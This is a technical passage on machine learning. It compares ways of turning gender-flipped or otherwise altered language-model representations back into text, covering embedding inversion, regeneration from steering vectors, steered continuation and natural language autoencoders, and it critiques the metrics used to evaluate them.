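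$$f(h) = f_{c'}^{-1}\big(f_c(h)\big).$$

In the earlier toy example, if both groups are bell-shaped, MUtE and MiMiC both change the coordinate 3 to 1. They give different answers when the groups have other shapes. The value 3 lies at the 84th percentile of the bell-shaped source group. If the target group had the same mean and spread as before but followed an exponential distribution, which has a long upper tail, MUtE would return that group's 84th percentile, about 0.7. MiMiC would still return 1.

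The first round moves the median of each group to zero in every coordinate, so most of a flip is a shift from the middle of one group to the middle of the other. Saillenfest wants this bias because the method could otherwise pair people arbitrarily. Matching two groups does not determine who corresponds to whom, because infinitely many maps turn one continuous distribution into another, as De Lara and Ganassali (2025) explain in *What is a good matching of probability measures?*. If we rotated MUtE's shared bell-shaped cloud by any angle before mapping it back, the groups would match just as well, but nearly everyone would have a different counterpart. On a single axis, keeping people in percentile order gives one map, but in many dimensions there are several reasonable notions of order, which give different maps. De Lara and Ganassali argue that choosing among these maps as counterfactuals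 amounts to a causal assumption, which data on the two groups cannot test.

### The decoding test

For the text experiment, Saillenfest fitted a four-round map to GTR embeddings from *Bias in Bios* and used the true gender labels to choose each vector's transformation. He decoded 628 test biographies of under 32 tokens, less than 1% of the test set. The length limit came from the passages used to train the inversion model. The reference texts are the same biographies with gendered words swapped by rule. The flip rate here is the share of gendered words in the output that match the target gender.

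| Vector that was decoded | BLEU | ROUGE (single words / word pairs / longest shared series) | Flip rate | BERTScore |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Embedding of the reference | 78.68 | .92 / .80 / .88 | .98 | .98 |
| Mean shift | 61.00 | .84 / .64 / .78 | .46 | .97 |
| Linear optimal transport (MiMiC) | 60.45 | .85 / .65 / .78 | .65 | .97 |
| MUtE | 32.93 | .67 / .38 / .57 | .85 | .93 |
| Linear surrogate of MUtE | 31.18 | .66 / .36 / .56 | .92 | .93 |

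The linear surrogate is a pair of linear regressions, one for each direction of the flip, that imitate MUtE's output.

The top row measures inversion error alone. Its vectors come from real texts that already have the target gender, so no intervention can have damaged them. A perfect decoder would reproduce each reference text exactly and score 100, so the decoder caused both the 21-point shortfall and the 2% of gendered words that came out wrong. This control also shows that the decoder's prior seldom overrides a pronoun that the vector encodes clearly, even when the pronoun is unusual for the job. Like a plain reconstruction, it does not measure the decoder's errors on altered vectors.

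### Deeper change or collateral damage?

MUtE flips many more gendered words than the mean shift or MiMiC, but its text overlaps far less with the references. Saillenfest concludes that the two linear methods have high overlap because they barely change the original text. He attributes MUtE's low overlap to a deeper change that keeps the core meaning.

He is right that overlap scores favor leaving the text unchanged. One of his examples begins "He received his BA in Mathematics Education from Mercyhurst College in Eric, Pennsylvania" and then mentions a PhD in mathematics from the University of South Carolina. The standard BLEU formula gives these approximate scores for this one sentence against its rule-edited reference.

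| Text | Gendered words flipped | BLEU |
| --- | --- | --- |
| The original, unchanged | 0 of 3 | 79 |
| MiMiC's output | 2 of 3 | 84 |
| MUtE's output | 3 of 3 | 51 |

An untouched copy scores 79 with no flips. The results for the 628 biographies include neither this baseline nor one for plain reconstructions, so it's hard to say how much of the linear methods' overlap is due to inaction. But "near-identity" overstates the case, because MiMiC changed about two thirds of the gendered words.

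The evidence that nothing else changes is weaker. Leaving every pronoun unflipped lowered the example sentence's score by 21 points. MUtE gets 85% of gendered words right and still scores 46 points below the decoded references, so most of its loss must come from words unrelated to pronouns. In the example, it moves Mercyhurst College to South Carolina and says the PhD is from "Eric University in Pennsylvania", which does not exist. Neither change follows from making the subject a woman. MUtE does better on a second example, about a researcher who applies game theory to queueing networks and inventory management. It keeps all the topics, although "queueing networks" becomes "stochastic queueing game networks".

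The BERTScore of .93 is weak evidence that the meaning survives. With the usual settings, unrelated English sentences often score above .8, and swapping one state for another barely lowers the score because their vectors are similar. Better evidence comes from a different experiment, in which Saillenfest added flipped BERT vectors to the training data of occupation classifiers. MUtE and MiMiC both reduced the gender gap to 0.099, but accuracy was 75.6% with MUtE and 73.3% with MiMiC, so MUtE evidently kept more information about people's jobs in those vectors. The experiment involved no decoding, so it doesn't show whether that information reaches the text.

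The linear surrogate casts doubt on Saillenfest's explanation for MUtE's higher flip rate, which is that MUtE matches finer features of the two groups' shapes, beyond their means and covariances. The surrogate is a linear map with a constant added, so it can only shift, stretch and rotate a group and cannot reshape those features. Yet it flips more gendered words than MUtE does. A simpler explanation is that both maps move the vectors farther than MiMiC, which moves them as little as it can.

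To test this, someone could lengthen the mean shift until it also flipped 85% of the gendered words, then compare BLEU scores. Canby and colleagues made a similar comparison by varying the strength of each intervention. If the longer mean shift kept its BLEU near 60, MUtE would be damaging the text more than the flip requires. If BLEU fell to about 33, the damage would be a result of flipping more words. The number of rounds is also worth varying, because Saillenfest needed 70 rounds to hide gender from a classifier on BERT vectors of biographies, while the decoding results cover only the four-round map.

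Some of the damage may also arise in the decoder. MUtE's output shares 67% of single words with the references but only 38% of word pairs, which suggests that many of the words are the same but arranged differently. Vec2text's uncorrected first guesses on Wikipedia passages showed the same pattern and had a BLEU of 31.9, close to MUtE's 32.93. Perhaps the corrector no longer works well on MUtE's altered vectors. Embedding the decoded texts again and comparing them with those vectors would give some indication of whether this is the case, but the study does not report that similarity.

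### What the scores miss

The flip rate counts only "he", "she", their other forms, and titles such as "Mr" and "Ms". It excludes first names and words such as "actress" or "mother". It also counts only words that appear in the output, so an output with one correct pronoun scores 100% even if the original had three.

An average flip rate can also hide inconsistent texts. MiMiC's version of the mathematics biography begins "He received her BA", which counts as partly flipped even though the pronouns conflict. A flip rate of .65 could mean that 65% of texts flipped completely or that most texts mix genders, which readers would find much worse. MiMiC may have done better with human readers partly because they gave one answer per text. They saw the target gender 82% to 86% of the time, though Avitan and colleagues also used an inverter trained on biographies. The share of texts in which every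 gendered word agrees with the target would be a more informative measure.

Overlap scores have the opposite weakness, because they penalize harmless changes as well as false ones. In the game-theory example, "projects concerning data analysis" becomes "projects related to data analysis", which lowers the BLEU score just as an invented university does.

The references are restrictive as well. A rule that swaps pronouns and titles leaves the first name alone, so a biography of Diana becomes one about a man named Diana. A decoder that changed the name to Daniel would score lower for a reasonable choice. The references also define gender only as a list of words. If the encoder links gender to subtler features of the text, as Avitan and colleagues believe, a decoder that expressed them would look inaccurate when compared with these references. Saillenfest's "deeper change" could in principle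 be of that kind, but his printed examples show no sign of it.

### When a pediatrician becomes a nurse

Some off-target changes are obviously connected to gender. In the study by Avitan and colleagues, for example, the pediatrician Dr. Ahn gained a nursing credential along with "she". Depending on what the text is for, this could count as part of what gender means in the data, a stereotype, or a mistake.

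Lin, Morency and Ben-Michael (2024), in *Isolated Causal Effects of Natural Language*, separate two questions that people often run together. They study how wording affects readers, but their definitions also apply to a model's predictions. Split a text into the concept $a$, which is 0 or 1, and the rest of the text $r$. The *isolated effect* uses the same distribution $P^*$ of the rest for both values of the concept:

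$$\tau_{\text{isolated}} = \mathbb{E}_{r \sim P^*}\left[\,m(1, r) - m(0, r)\,\right].$$

The *natural effect* lets the rest vary as it does in real texts:

$$\tau_{\text{natural}} = \mathbb{E}\left[\,m(1, r) \mid a = 1\,\right] - \mathbb{E}\left[\,m(0, r) \mid a = 0\,\right].$$

The concept effect, which holds the rest of the text fixed, is an isolated effect.

The *total effect* lies between these and includes only those other changes that the concept itself causes. In *LIBERTy*, Toker, Calderon and colleagues (2026) generate texts for measuring it. They write down a causal graph, give one concept a new value, and recompute everything that depends on it while holding all random influences fixed. A language model then writes the new text. If the graph for a CV had an arrow from gender to work experience, changing the gender could change the work experience too. Toker and colleagues consider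 human-written edits an imperfect substitute for counterfactuals produced this way.

The choice can change the answer enormously. Suppose a classifier gives these probabilities that the subject of a biography is a physician.

| | Text about a physician's work | Text about a nurse's work |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Man | 0.80 | 0.10 |
| Woman | 0.76 | 0.06 |

In the data, 80% of the men and 40% of the women are physicians, and the others are nurses. Suppose half of this difference is due to gender's influence on careers and half to how the biographies were collected. The men's average prediction is 0.66. The effect of turning them into women depends on what else is allowed to change.

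| What changes along with gender | Physicians after the flip | Average prediction | Effect |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Nothing (isolated effect) | 80% | 0.62 | −0.04 |
| Jobs, as far as gender causes them (total effect) | 60% | 0.48 | −0.18 |
| Jobs, as they occur in the data (natural effect) | 40% | 0.34 | −0.32 |

Each of the three numbers correctly measures a different thing. But an intervention that matches the groups perfectly produces the last one, and anyone who mistook it for the isolated effect would think the classifier eight times as sensitive to gender as it is.

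There are good reasons to want correlated content to change along with the concept. *Text-Transport* (2023) focuses on natural effects because optimism nearly always accompanies positive emotion in real language, and the effect of optimism without positive emotion is hard to interpret. *Transport-based Counterfactual Models* (2021) proposes maps between groups as a replacement for causal graphs, which are usually unknown, and considers it an advantage that these maps don't treat features as independently adjustable. However, a map between groups can't distinguish jobs that gender influenced from jobs that merely correlate with gender in the dataset.

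If the goal is to measure the isolated effect of gender, Dr. Ahn's nursing credential is an error, whatever caused it. It's also hard to defend as part of a total effect, because the decoded Dr. Ahn still has the same medical school and a pediatric residency. If gender had redirected the career into nursing, it would have diverged well before certification. The credential could still help show what the intervention changed, provided it came from the altered vector and not from the decoder's prior.

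Holding everything else fixed is itself difficult, because some of the rest may belong to the concept. In *What's Sex Got to Do With Fair Machine Learning?*, Hu and Kohler-Hausmann (2020) argue that many supposed effects of sex are part of what sex is as a social status. On their view, holding all of these fixed would leave no separate trait to change. A statistical version of the problem appears in the work of Lin and colleagues. Estimating an isolated effect from existing texts requires *overlap*, meaning that both values of the concept can occur with any given version of the rest. When the concept is gender, a fuller description of the rest of a biography comes closer to determining the gender, so fewer comparable biographies of the other gender remain. A coarser description leaves more of them but may omit something that affects the prediction.

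### Editing the sentence instead of the vector

Editing the text directly can keep everything but the concept fixed by design. *Naturalistic Causal Probing for Morpho-Syntax* (Amini, Pimentel and colleagues, 2022) does this for Spanish, where changing a noun's gender affects other words. Its program parses a sentence into a dependency tree, which records which words depend grammatically on which. It then changes the gender of a noun that refers to a person or animal and adjusts the words that agree with it. "El programador talentoso escribió el código" (the talented programmer wrote the code) becomes "La programadora talentosa escribió el código". The article before "código" stays masculine because it agrees with that noun.

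The program leaves the context unchanged even when the result is bizarre. For example, it turns a sentence about a woman who gave birth to six babies into one about a man who did. Amini and colleagues allow this deliberately because it breaks the link between grammatical gender and the meanings that usually accompany it. The program also makes mistakes. A native speaker checked 100 edited sentences, half changed in gender and half changed between singular and plural, and found that 73 were accurate counterfactuals.

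With such pairs, Amini and colleagues could estimate the effect of gender on a noun's hidden state in two ways:

$$\delta_{\text{paired}} = \frac{1}{|S|}\sum_{s \in S}\left[\,\mathrm{enc}(s_{\text{masc}}) - \mathrm{enc}(s_{\text{fem}})\,\right], \qquad \delta_{\text{naive}} = \mu_{\text{masc}} - \mu_{\text{fem}} .$$

The paired estimate compares each sentence with its own edited version, so the context cancels out. The naive estimate compares the average masculine sentence with the average feminine one, which is the same calculation as the mean shift. The paired estimates from two collections of Spanish text pointed in very similar directions. The naive estimates agreed less well, as expected if they also reflected the topics of each collection.

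The practical difference was small, however. Amini and colleagues hid a word, added each estimated shift to its hidden state, and compared the model's predictions for the word with its predictions after a real edit of the sentence. When the hidden word was an article, the naive shift removed 78% of the average difference between the original and edited predictions, and the paired shift removed 86%. For grammatical number instead of gender, the naive shift did slightly better.

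Correlated content appears to be a bigger problem for vectors that represent whole sentences. Classifiers predicted a noun's gender from such vectors with over 90% accuracy on ordinary sentences, but only about 60% once the test included the edited versions. They had evidently relied more on context, such as a mention of giving birth, than on gender itself. The biography experiments also use one vector per text, so their interventions may have the same weakness, although Spanish grammatical gender differs from the gender of a person in an English biography.

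Averaging $\mathrm{enc}(s^*) - \mathrm{enc}(s)$ over rule-edited biographies would give a shift in which differences between men's and women's jobs cancel out. This may not be worth doing for gender, since the rules already produce the edited text without a decoder. It would be more useful for a concept such as tone, which no simple rule can edit. People would have to write the pairs by hand, but only enough to estimate a direction rather than one for every text.

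## Can a language model write the counterfactual from the altered state?

A language model that writes from left to right can decode its own hidden states, because its last layer turns them into words. A researcher can therefore alter those states while the model runs and read the output, without a separate inversion model. This works well for changing what a model writes in general. It is less reliable for showing how a particular biography would read with the gender flipped, and how much less reliable it is depends on the task.

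In *regeneration*, the researcher finds a vector from which the model reproduces an existing sentence, edits the vector, and has the model write from it again. In *continuation*, the model is given an opening and writes the rest while an intervention alters its hidden states. For the lawyer's biography, regeneration is meant to keep the same degrees from the same schools and replace "she" with "he". Continuation keeps only the opening few words, so the rest of the biography may not mention Emory or Houston.

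### Regenerating a sentence from one vector

Early work trained text autoencoders to turn altered representations into text. A text autoencoder has an encoder that compresses a sentence into a fixed-length vector and a decoder that reconstructs the sentence from it. Once the two have been trained together, researchers can edit the vector before decoding it, for example to turn a negative review into a positive one. But every autoencoder needs its own training, and similar sentences don't always get similar vectors. Denoising autoencoders, which learn to restore corrupted sentences, map similar sentences to similar vectors more consistently.

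Subramani, Suresh and Peters (2022), in *Extracting Latent Steering Vectors from Pretrained Language Models*, showed that an ordinary pretrained model can do the job without any such training. They used the smallest GPT-2, with 117 million parameters and 12 layers, and never changed its weights. For each sentence $x$, they started from a random vector $z$ with 768 entries, added it to the model's hidden states, and adjusted it by gradient descent until the model gave the sentence as high a probability as possible:

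$$\hat{z} = \arg\max_{z} \sum_{t=1}^{T} \log p\,(x_t \mid x_{<t},\, z).$$

To test the result, they gave GPT-2 only a start-of-sentence token, added $\hat{z}$, and took the most probable token at every step. The test set had 64 sentences from each of four sources (film dialogue, books, news and Wikipedia), each 5 to 128 words long. How well GPT-2 reproduced the sentences depended on where in the network they added $\hat{z}$.

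| Where the vector enters | At which tokens | BLEU |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Word embeddings, before the first layer | All | 33.99 |
| Layer 6, after attention | All | 100.0 |
| Layer 6, after attention | First only | 99.80 |
| Layer 7, after the feed-forward step | First only | 99.25 |
| Just before the output layer | All | 6.72 |

Adding one vector at one token in the middle of the network is enough to make the model reproduce a whole sentence almost perfectly. If the vector is added just before the output layer, the model has almost no computation left to use it.

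Recovering a sentence from its vector relies partly on what GPT-2 has learned about English. Recovery was worse when Subramani and colleagues shuffled the words of the book sentences, and worse still for random tokens. They also fitted eight vectors from different random starts to each of the 64 book sentences. For 63 of the sentences, all eight vectors reproduced the text exactly. The average of the eight also worked, with a BLEU of 99.4. Each sentence therefore has a region of vectors that decode to it.

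Vectors outside these regions decode poorly. Subramani and colleagues drew 24 random vectors with the same mean and variance in each coordinate as 4,000 fitted ones. Five decoded to full sentences, and the other 19 gave single words or fragments, such as "kitchen". To decode well, an edited vector has to fall in a region that belongs to some sentence, and the fitting doesn't guarantee that it will.

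A fitted vector also differs from the representations in the biography experiments because $\hat{z}$ is fitted by gradient descent to a text we already have, rather than computed by GPT-2 as it reads the sentence. The method therefore can't decode a GTR embedding that MiMiC has altered, or show what MiMiC did to it. It does provide a nearly exact starting point for an edit, with almost none of the inversion error that affects vec2text.

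### Nothing happens, and then the sentence flips

For the edit, Subramani and colleagues used reviews from Yelp. They fitted vectors to 100 positive and 100 negative sentences, took the difference between the two averages, and added a multiple of it to the vector of each test sentence:

$$\hat{z}_{\text{new}} = \hat{z} + \lambda\,(\bar{z}_{\text{target}} - \bar{z}_{\text{source}}).$$

At $\lambda = 1$ this is exactly the mean shift. These are some of their printed results.

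| Original | λ = 0.5 | λ = 1.0 | λ = 1.5 | λ = 2.0 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| "the taste is excellent!" | unchanged | unchanged | "the taste is bitter and bitter taste is bitter taste is bitter" | "the taste is unpleasant." |
| "it was delicious!" | unchanged | unchanged | "it was a very bad night." | as at 1.5 |
| "it is always good to find quality local spots when traveling." | unchanged | unchanged | loses only the word "quality" | "it was always going to be a long time." |
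| "the desserts were very bland." | unchanged | unchanged | "the desserts were very tasty." | as at 1.5 |
| "my goodness it was so gross." | unchanged | unchanged | unchanged | "my goodness it was so good." |
| "fries aren't worth coming back." | "fries are good." | as at 0.5 | as at 0.5 | as at 0.5 |

The paper prints ten such sentences. A full mean shift leaves seven of them unchanged, and all ten have changed at $\lambda = 2$. The threshold varies between sentences, since three of the five negative ones already change at $\lambda = 0.5$.

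Greedy decoding, which always takes the most probable token, probably accounts for much of this. Suppose the model's score for "bland" is 6 points higher than its score for "tasty", and each unit of the offset closes the gap by 5 points. The word will switch at $\lambda = 6/5 = 1.2$, so the text is identical at 0.5 and 1.0 and different at 1.5. Fitting widens the gap, because gradient descent keeps raising the probability of the original words. An offset that leaves the sentence unchanged may therefore still have moved the probabilities most of the way to a switch.

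Once one word has changed, the model predicts every later word from a new context, so the rest of the sentence can diverge from the original. The dessert example is close to a perfect counterfactual. "It was a very bad night" flips the sentiment but no longer mentions the food, and "it was always going to be a long time" hardly reads as a negative review. Subramani and colleagues found that large offsets often hurt fluency and made the model repeat words. They also found that turning negative sentences positive worked better than the reverse.

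The evaluation measured how often a RoBERTa classifier assigned the target sentiment to the output and how much of the original wording survived, over the whole test set. The results were about as good as those of autoencoders built for the task, although computing the offset required only 200 labeled sentences. Systems that borrow techniques from machine translation did significantly better, but on a different test set.

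Their results on 19 other style changes, such as turning active sentences into passive ones, deserve more caution. They report scores comparable to specialized systems' on several tasks that require only small edits. They obtained those scores with $\lambda = 0.25$, a smaller offset than in any of their printed sentiment examples, and the scores measure single-word overlap with a reference. As with the biography scores, they give no baseline score for an unedited copy of the input.

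### Whole paragraphs in a single token

Sastre and Rosá (2025), in *Memory Tokens*, put the trained vector at the input instead of in the middle of the network. They added one new token to a model's vocabulary, froze everything else, and adjusted the token's embedding until the model, given that token alone, reproduced a chosen passage. They tested 20 passages of each of three kinds. The table shows how many the model reproduced exactly.

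| Model | English, about 23 tokens | English, about 213 tokens | Spanish, about 237 tokens |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-2 | 11 | 0 | 0 |
| Llama 3.2 1B | 15 | 1 | 3 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 17 | 7 | 3 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 20 | 20 | 20 |

A biography of 72 tokens would fit easily with the largest model. Fitting the vector took about 18 seconds for a short English passage and two minutes for a long one on an A100 graphics processor. *Cramming 1568 Tokens into a Single Vector and Back Again* (2025) fit much longer text with the same model, again using one vector of 4,096 numbers.

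Exact matches matter more than partial scores in this kind of work. Sastre and Rosá also report the share of tokens that the model predicts correctly when it is given the correct preceding text each time. Llama 3.2 1B scored 60% on the long English passages but reproduced only one passage in 20 exactly. *Progressive Cramming* (2026) describes an extreme case in which about 1% of predictions were wrong under this kind of scoring, but free generation had 0% accuracy because each mistake led to others.

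Sastre and Rosá stored text in memory tokens but did not edit the vectors, so their results don't show that editing a memory token could flip the gender in its text. One reason to doubt that it could is that, without further training, they could not get a model to use the stored text for anything except repeating it. *Progressive Cramming* argues that a vector that encoded meaning should preserve the model's abilities on other tasks, and reports that those abilities suffer. A vector can evidently make a model recite a passage without having a "gender" part that anyone could change separately.

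Related work has so far only blended two texts. *Better Prompt Compression Without Multi-Layer Perceptrons* (2025) trains an encoder to compress a prompt into vectors from which a frozen model can regenerate it, then interpolates between the vectors of two prompts. *Efficient Embedding-based Synthetic Data Generation for Complex Reasoning Tasks* (2026) averages the embeddings of two examples and generates new training examples by prompting a model to copy the result. Blending changes everything that differs between the two texts, whereas a counterfactual should change only one concept.

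### Continuing from altered states

Continuation does not require fitting a vector to each text. The researcher computes one intervention from two groups of texts and applies it while the model writes, but must choose where in the network and at which tokens to apply it.

Singh and colleagues altered the last hidden state, just before the model predicts the next token, at every step of generation. A change there directly affects only the choice of the next token, and it influences later tokens only through the words already chosen. Ravfogel, Svete and colleagues applied MiMiC at layer 16 of both GPT-2 XL and Llama 3 8B, also at every token. A change in the middle of the network passes through the remaining layers, and attention carries it to later tokens. The steered states almost surely match no prompt, but a model can still continue from them.

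Singh and colleagues first tested MiMiC on generated text by trying to reduce toxicity. They fitted MiMiC and the mean shift to the last-token hidden states of sentences that people had labeled toxic or non-toxic. They then had GPT-2 Large continue 10,000 harmless prompts, 25 times each, for up to 20 tokens. They altered a hidden state only when it was closer to the average toxic state than to the average non-toxic one. Perspective API, an automatic toxicity scorer, rated the continuations from 0 to 1. The table shows the score of each prompt's most toxic continuation, averaged over all prompts, and the perplexity computed with GPT-2 XL. Lower is better for both.

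| Method | Worst-case toxicity | Perplexity |
| --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-2 Large, no intervention | 0.39 | 24.66 |
| Mean shift | 0.33 | 28.00 |
| MiMiC | 0.29 | 30.7 |
| MiMiC, applied to every state | 0.17 | 36.44 |
| DExperts, which uses additional trained models | 0.21 | 27.15 |

MiMiC cut worst-case toxicity by about a quarter without retraining the model, with some loss of fluency. Applying it to every state cut toxicity more than any other method in the study, including DExperts, but raised perplexity on ordinary Wikipedia text from 22.6 to 54.0. The selective version raised it only to 24.2, so the condition about the nearer average evidently prevents much of the increase.

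Singh and colleagues suggest that their results may have been limited by a mismatch between fitting the interventions to states at the ends of complete sentences and applying them in the middle of unfinished ones. Ravfogel and colleagues introduced a similar mismatch when they fitted MiMiC to averages over all the tokens of a biography and then applied it to one token at a time.

Singh and colleagues got their results on gender bias from classifiers trained on altered vectors. They got a similar result for dialect in the same way, using tweets in African-American and Standard American English. They did not measure bias in generated text.

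### The same prompt can give two stories anyway

One toxicity example begins with the release of audio recordings of two Liberal operatives. Without steering, GPT-2 attributes the release to the Canadian Broadcasting Corporation and then quotes an insult about Donald Trump. With steering, the insult is gone, but the source is now an Australian anti-corruption group. The intervention may have caused the switch to Australia, but chance could explain it just as well.

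A language model computes a probability for every possible next token, and a random draw then picks one. Suppose that after "is an assistant professor of", a model gives education a probability of 40% and sociology and physics 30% each. Two runs with no intervention at all would name different fields with probability

$$1 - (0.4^2 + 0.3^2 + 0.3^2) = 0.66.$$

A steered and an unsteered run would therefore usually name different fields even if steering had no effect on that choice. This makes any single pair of texts nearly useless as evidence of side effects, although it barely affects the toxicity averages, because random differences largely cancel out over 250,000 continuations. Always taking the most probable token removes the randomness, but the unsteered model then writes its own continuation, which is seldom the text we wanted a counterfactual of.

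Ravfogel, Svete and colleagues (2024), in *Gumbel Counterfactual Generation from Language Models*, isolate the effect of an intervention by reusing the random noise from sampling. Drawing a token at random is equivalent to adding noise from a Gumbel distribution to every token's score and taking the highest total. Given an existing text, they draw noise values under which the original model would have written that text, then run the altered model with the same values. An intervention that did nothing would return the text word for word, so any difference comes from the intervention. They tested this on 500 continuations of Wikipedia openings, most of which had nothing to do with the concept being changed. Editing one fact in GPT-2 XL, such as changing the Louvre's location to Rome, had the smallest side effects, with an edit distance of 10–15% between original and counterfactual. Gender steering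 changed much that was unrelated to gender. In Llama 3 8B, for instance, it changed the location of a moth species from Sri Lanka to New Guinea.

This partly ties a continuation to an existing text, but only token by token, and the tie weakens after the first difference. If the steered text has one extra word, the noise that favored "education" at position 12 may now apply where the sentence needs a verb. In one printed biography, steering GPT-2 XL on gender moved Jonathan Fleischmann from a department of education in Chicago to one of microbiology in San Francisco, but the text still described him as a man. None of the five printed gender-steered biographies has a female pronoun, and the only one that originally had a "she" lost it. The prompts kept first names such as Jonathan and Joel, which may have outweighed the intervention.

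The method also assumes that the model draws tokens using Gumbel noise. Other ways of drawing tokens give the same probabilities but different counterfactuals, and no amount of generated text can show which is right. Ravfogel and colleagues defend the Gumbel version partly because it replaces a token only when the intervention multiplies the replacement's probability by a larger factor than the original token's. *Gumbel Machine* (2026) has since used the same kind of noise to keep an altered piece of student writing close to a real one, though it changes the prompt rather than the hidden states.

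### Preserving the profession instead of the words

In *Abstract Counterfactuals for Language Model Agents*, Pona, Kazemi and colleagues (2025) preserve a property $Y$ that the user names, such as the profession of the person in a biography, rather than trying to preserve individual tokens.

1. Classify the original text. Suppose it is about a journalist.
2. Infer the noise that would explain this value of $Y$, and use it to estimate how likely each profession is once the intervention is in place.
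3. Sample many texts from the steered model, and reweight them so that their professions follow the estimate from step 2.

If $P(a)$ is the steered model's probability of writing text $a$, $P(y)$ the share of its texts with profession $y$, and $P'(y)$ the estimate from step 2, the new probability is

$$P'(a) = P(a)\sum_{y} P'(y)\,\frac{P(y \mid a)}{P(y)}.$$

Suppose half of the steered texts are about journalists and step 2 gives a 90% probability of a journalist. If the classifier is certain about each text, texts about journalists become 0.9/0.5 = 1.8 times as likely as before, and all others become 0.1/0.5 = 0.2 times as likely. Steps 1 and 3 need only samples of text, but the gender intervention requires access to the hidden states.

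Pona and colleagues compared their method with the token-level method on 250 biographies. They gave GPT-2 XL the first eight tokens of each and used MiMiC to steer it from male to female. The most likely profession changed in 4% of cases with their method and in 40% with the token-level one. When they used topics that another language model found in the texts instead of a list of professions, the rates were 12% and 38%. The two methods produced similar mixes of male and female pronouns, so keeping the profession did not undo the change in gender.

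The 4% is partly a result of the design, because the classifier that judges whether the profession survived is also the one the method uses to reweight the texts. The classifier also makes mistakes. In the example Pona and colleagues give, the original text describes a reporter from New Jersey who wrote for the *News of the World* and founded a news website. The token-level version turns him into a woman with a law degree who edits a weekly column, and the classifier labels her an attorney. The abstract version describes a Ms. Williams, a public television reporter who has worked "on eight continents". She is a journalist, as intended, but the text no longer mentions the newspaper, the website or anything else that identified the original person.

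That is acceptable for Pona and colleagues' purpose, which is to ask whether an AI agent would have acted just as cautiously in a different situation, but it is a very loose counterfactual for a particular biography. Naming a property $Y$ in advance also partly settles what should stay fixed when gender changes. If $Y$ is the profession, the method suppresses changes of job whether they come from a side effect, a stereotype in the model, or gender's influence on careers. A reader who wants an isolated effect may welcome this, but schools, employers and cities can still change freely unless the user includes them in $Y$. The more $Y$ includes, the fewer sampled texts will match, and the compute needed for sampling is already the main limitation they name.

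### Compared with an inversion model

| | Inversion model | Regeneration from a fitted vector | Steered continuation |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Access needed | The encoder's output vectors, and an inverter trained for that encoder | The model's weights and gradients, and the original sentence | The hidden states during generation; reusing noise also requires every token's score |
| Length of text in tests with an edit | Under 32 tokens in one biography study, up to 64 in the other | Single sentences from reviews | Often 20 to 25 new tokens after a prompt |
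| Attachment to the original | Everything that the embedding preserves | Nearly exact before the edit | The prompt, plus individual tokens with reused noise or a chosen property with the abstract method |
| Main sources of error | Inversion error, the language prior, and altered vectors unlike those in training | No visible change below the threshold, repetition or lost content above it | Sampling luck, drift after the first changed word, and interventions fitted to a different kind of state |

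The differences in length partly reflect how the systems were trained, and an inverter trained on longer passages than Saillenfest's would accept longer biographies. A steered model can write text of any length, but longer text is more likely to drift from the original.

The access requirements are harder to get around. Someone who has only an altered GTR embedding can't use either of the other routes, because GTR is an encoder and doesn't write text. An inverter isn't needed to study how steering changes a chatbot's answers, because the steered answers can be read directly.

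Regeneration looks underused for flipping the gender in a given biography. Subramani and colleagues tried it on sentiment and style but not on gender, and only with the smallest GPT-2. A direct comparison would fit vectors to the same biographies that Saillenfest decoded, increase the offset for each one until the pronouns changed, and score the results against the same rule-edited references. If the rest of the text survived better than it does with vec2text, then vec2text would be a likely cause of much of the damage in the biography experiments. A result no better than vec2text's would be harder to interpret, because the two methods edit different vectors.

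## Can a trained model describe the altered state in words?

A language model can learn to describe another model's hidden states in English. When researchers used simple arithmetic to alter the hidden state of a single word, most descriptions contained the word that the change should have produced. Descriptions of longer texts usually get the subject right but often get details wrong. None of the studies below tested a gender-flipped biography.

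### From a state to a description and back

Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, introduced the natural language autoencoder (NLA), which Anthropic has used to audit its models before release. An NLA has two parts, and both start as copies of the model under study. The *verbalizer* receives a fixed prompt in which a hidden state $h$ takes the place of one token's embedding, and it writes a description $z$ of a few short paragraphs. The *reconstructor* keeps only the layers up to the one that $h$ came from. It reads the description, without access to $h$, and outputs a vector $\mathrm{rec}(z)$. The reward for a description is

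$$r(h, z) = -\lVert h - \mathrm{rec}(z) \rVert^2 .$$

The verbalizer learns by reinforcement learning, which makes descriptions with a higher reward more likely. The reconstructor learns by ordinary regression on the same descriptions. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues report the result as the *fraction of variance explained*,

$$\mathrm{FVE} = 1 - \frac{\mathbb{E}\,\lVert h - \mathrm{rec}(z) \rVert^2}{\mathbb{E}\,\lVert h - \bar{h} \rVert^2},$$

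where $\bar{h}$ is the average state. If states lie at an average squared distance of 0.5 from $\bar{h}$ and the reconstructions miss by 0.15, the FVE is 0.7. Always guessing the average would give 0.

The reward doesn't require readable English, and in early experiments some runs drifted into garbled text while the FVE kept rising. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues therefore first train both parts on summaries that Claude Opus 4.5 wrote of the text leading up to each state, then penalize the verbalizer for moving away from that style. The FVE is 0.3 to 0.4 after this first stage and 0.6 to 0.8 after reinforcement learning.

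An inversion model tries to return the input text, whereas an NLA describes a state in words. For example, Claude Opus 4.6 received the first line of a couplet, "He saw a carrot and had to grab it". The NLA's description of its state at the line break included a rhyme on "rabbit", which was not in the prompt and which the model had not yet written. For a flipped biography, an NLA might describe the text as being about a lawyer and probably continuing with "he". Such a description could help someone find out what an intervention did, but it couldn't replace the decoded counterfactual $s'$ when measuring the concept effect, because a profession classifier needs a biography as input.

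### King minus man plus woman

The experiment closest to a concept flip comes from Blasi Núñez, Barmina and colleagues (2026), in *Verbalizing Activation Differences with Natural Language Autoencoders*. They ran single words through a model, recorded the hidden state at each word, and combined the states by arithmetic:

$$h' = h_{\text{king}} + (h_{\text{woman}} - h_{\text{man}}).$$

This is the mean shift with only one word in each group. If the verbalizer can decode the result, its description should contain "queen". Blasi Núñez and colleagues built 30,176 such analogies from 573 word pairs. Using the NLAs that Fraser-Taliente and colleagues had released for four open models, they sampled four descriptions of each vector. The table shows percentages of descriptions. The "starting word" is the word being changed, here "king", and the "target" is "queen".

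| Model | Contain the starting word | Contain the target | Contain the target, if they contain neither "king" nor "woman" | Contain the target, if "king" alone never evoked it |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 45 | 80 | 91 | 79 |
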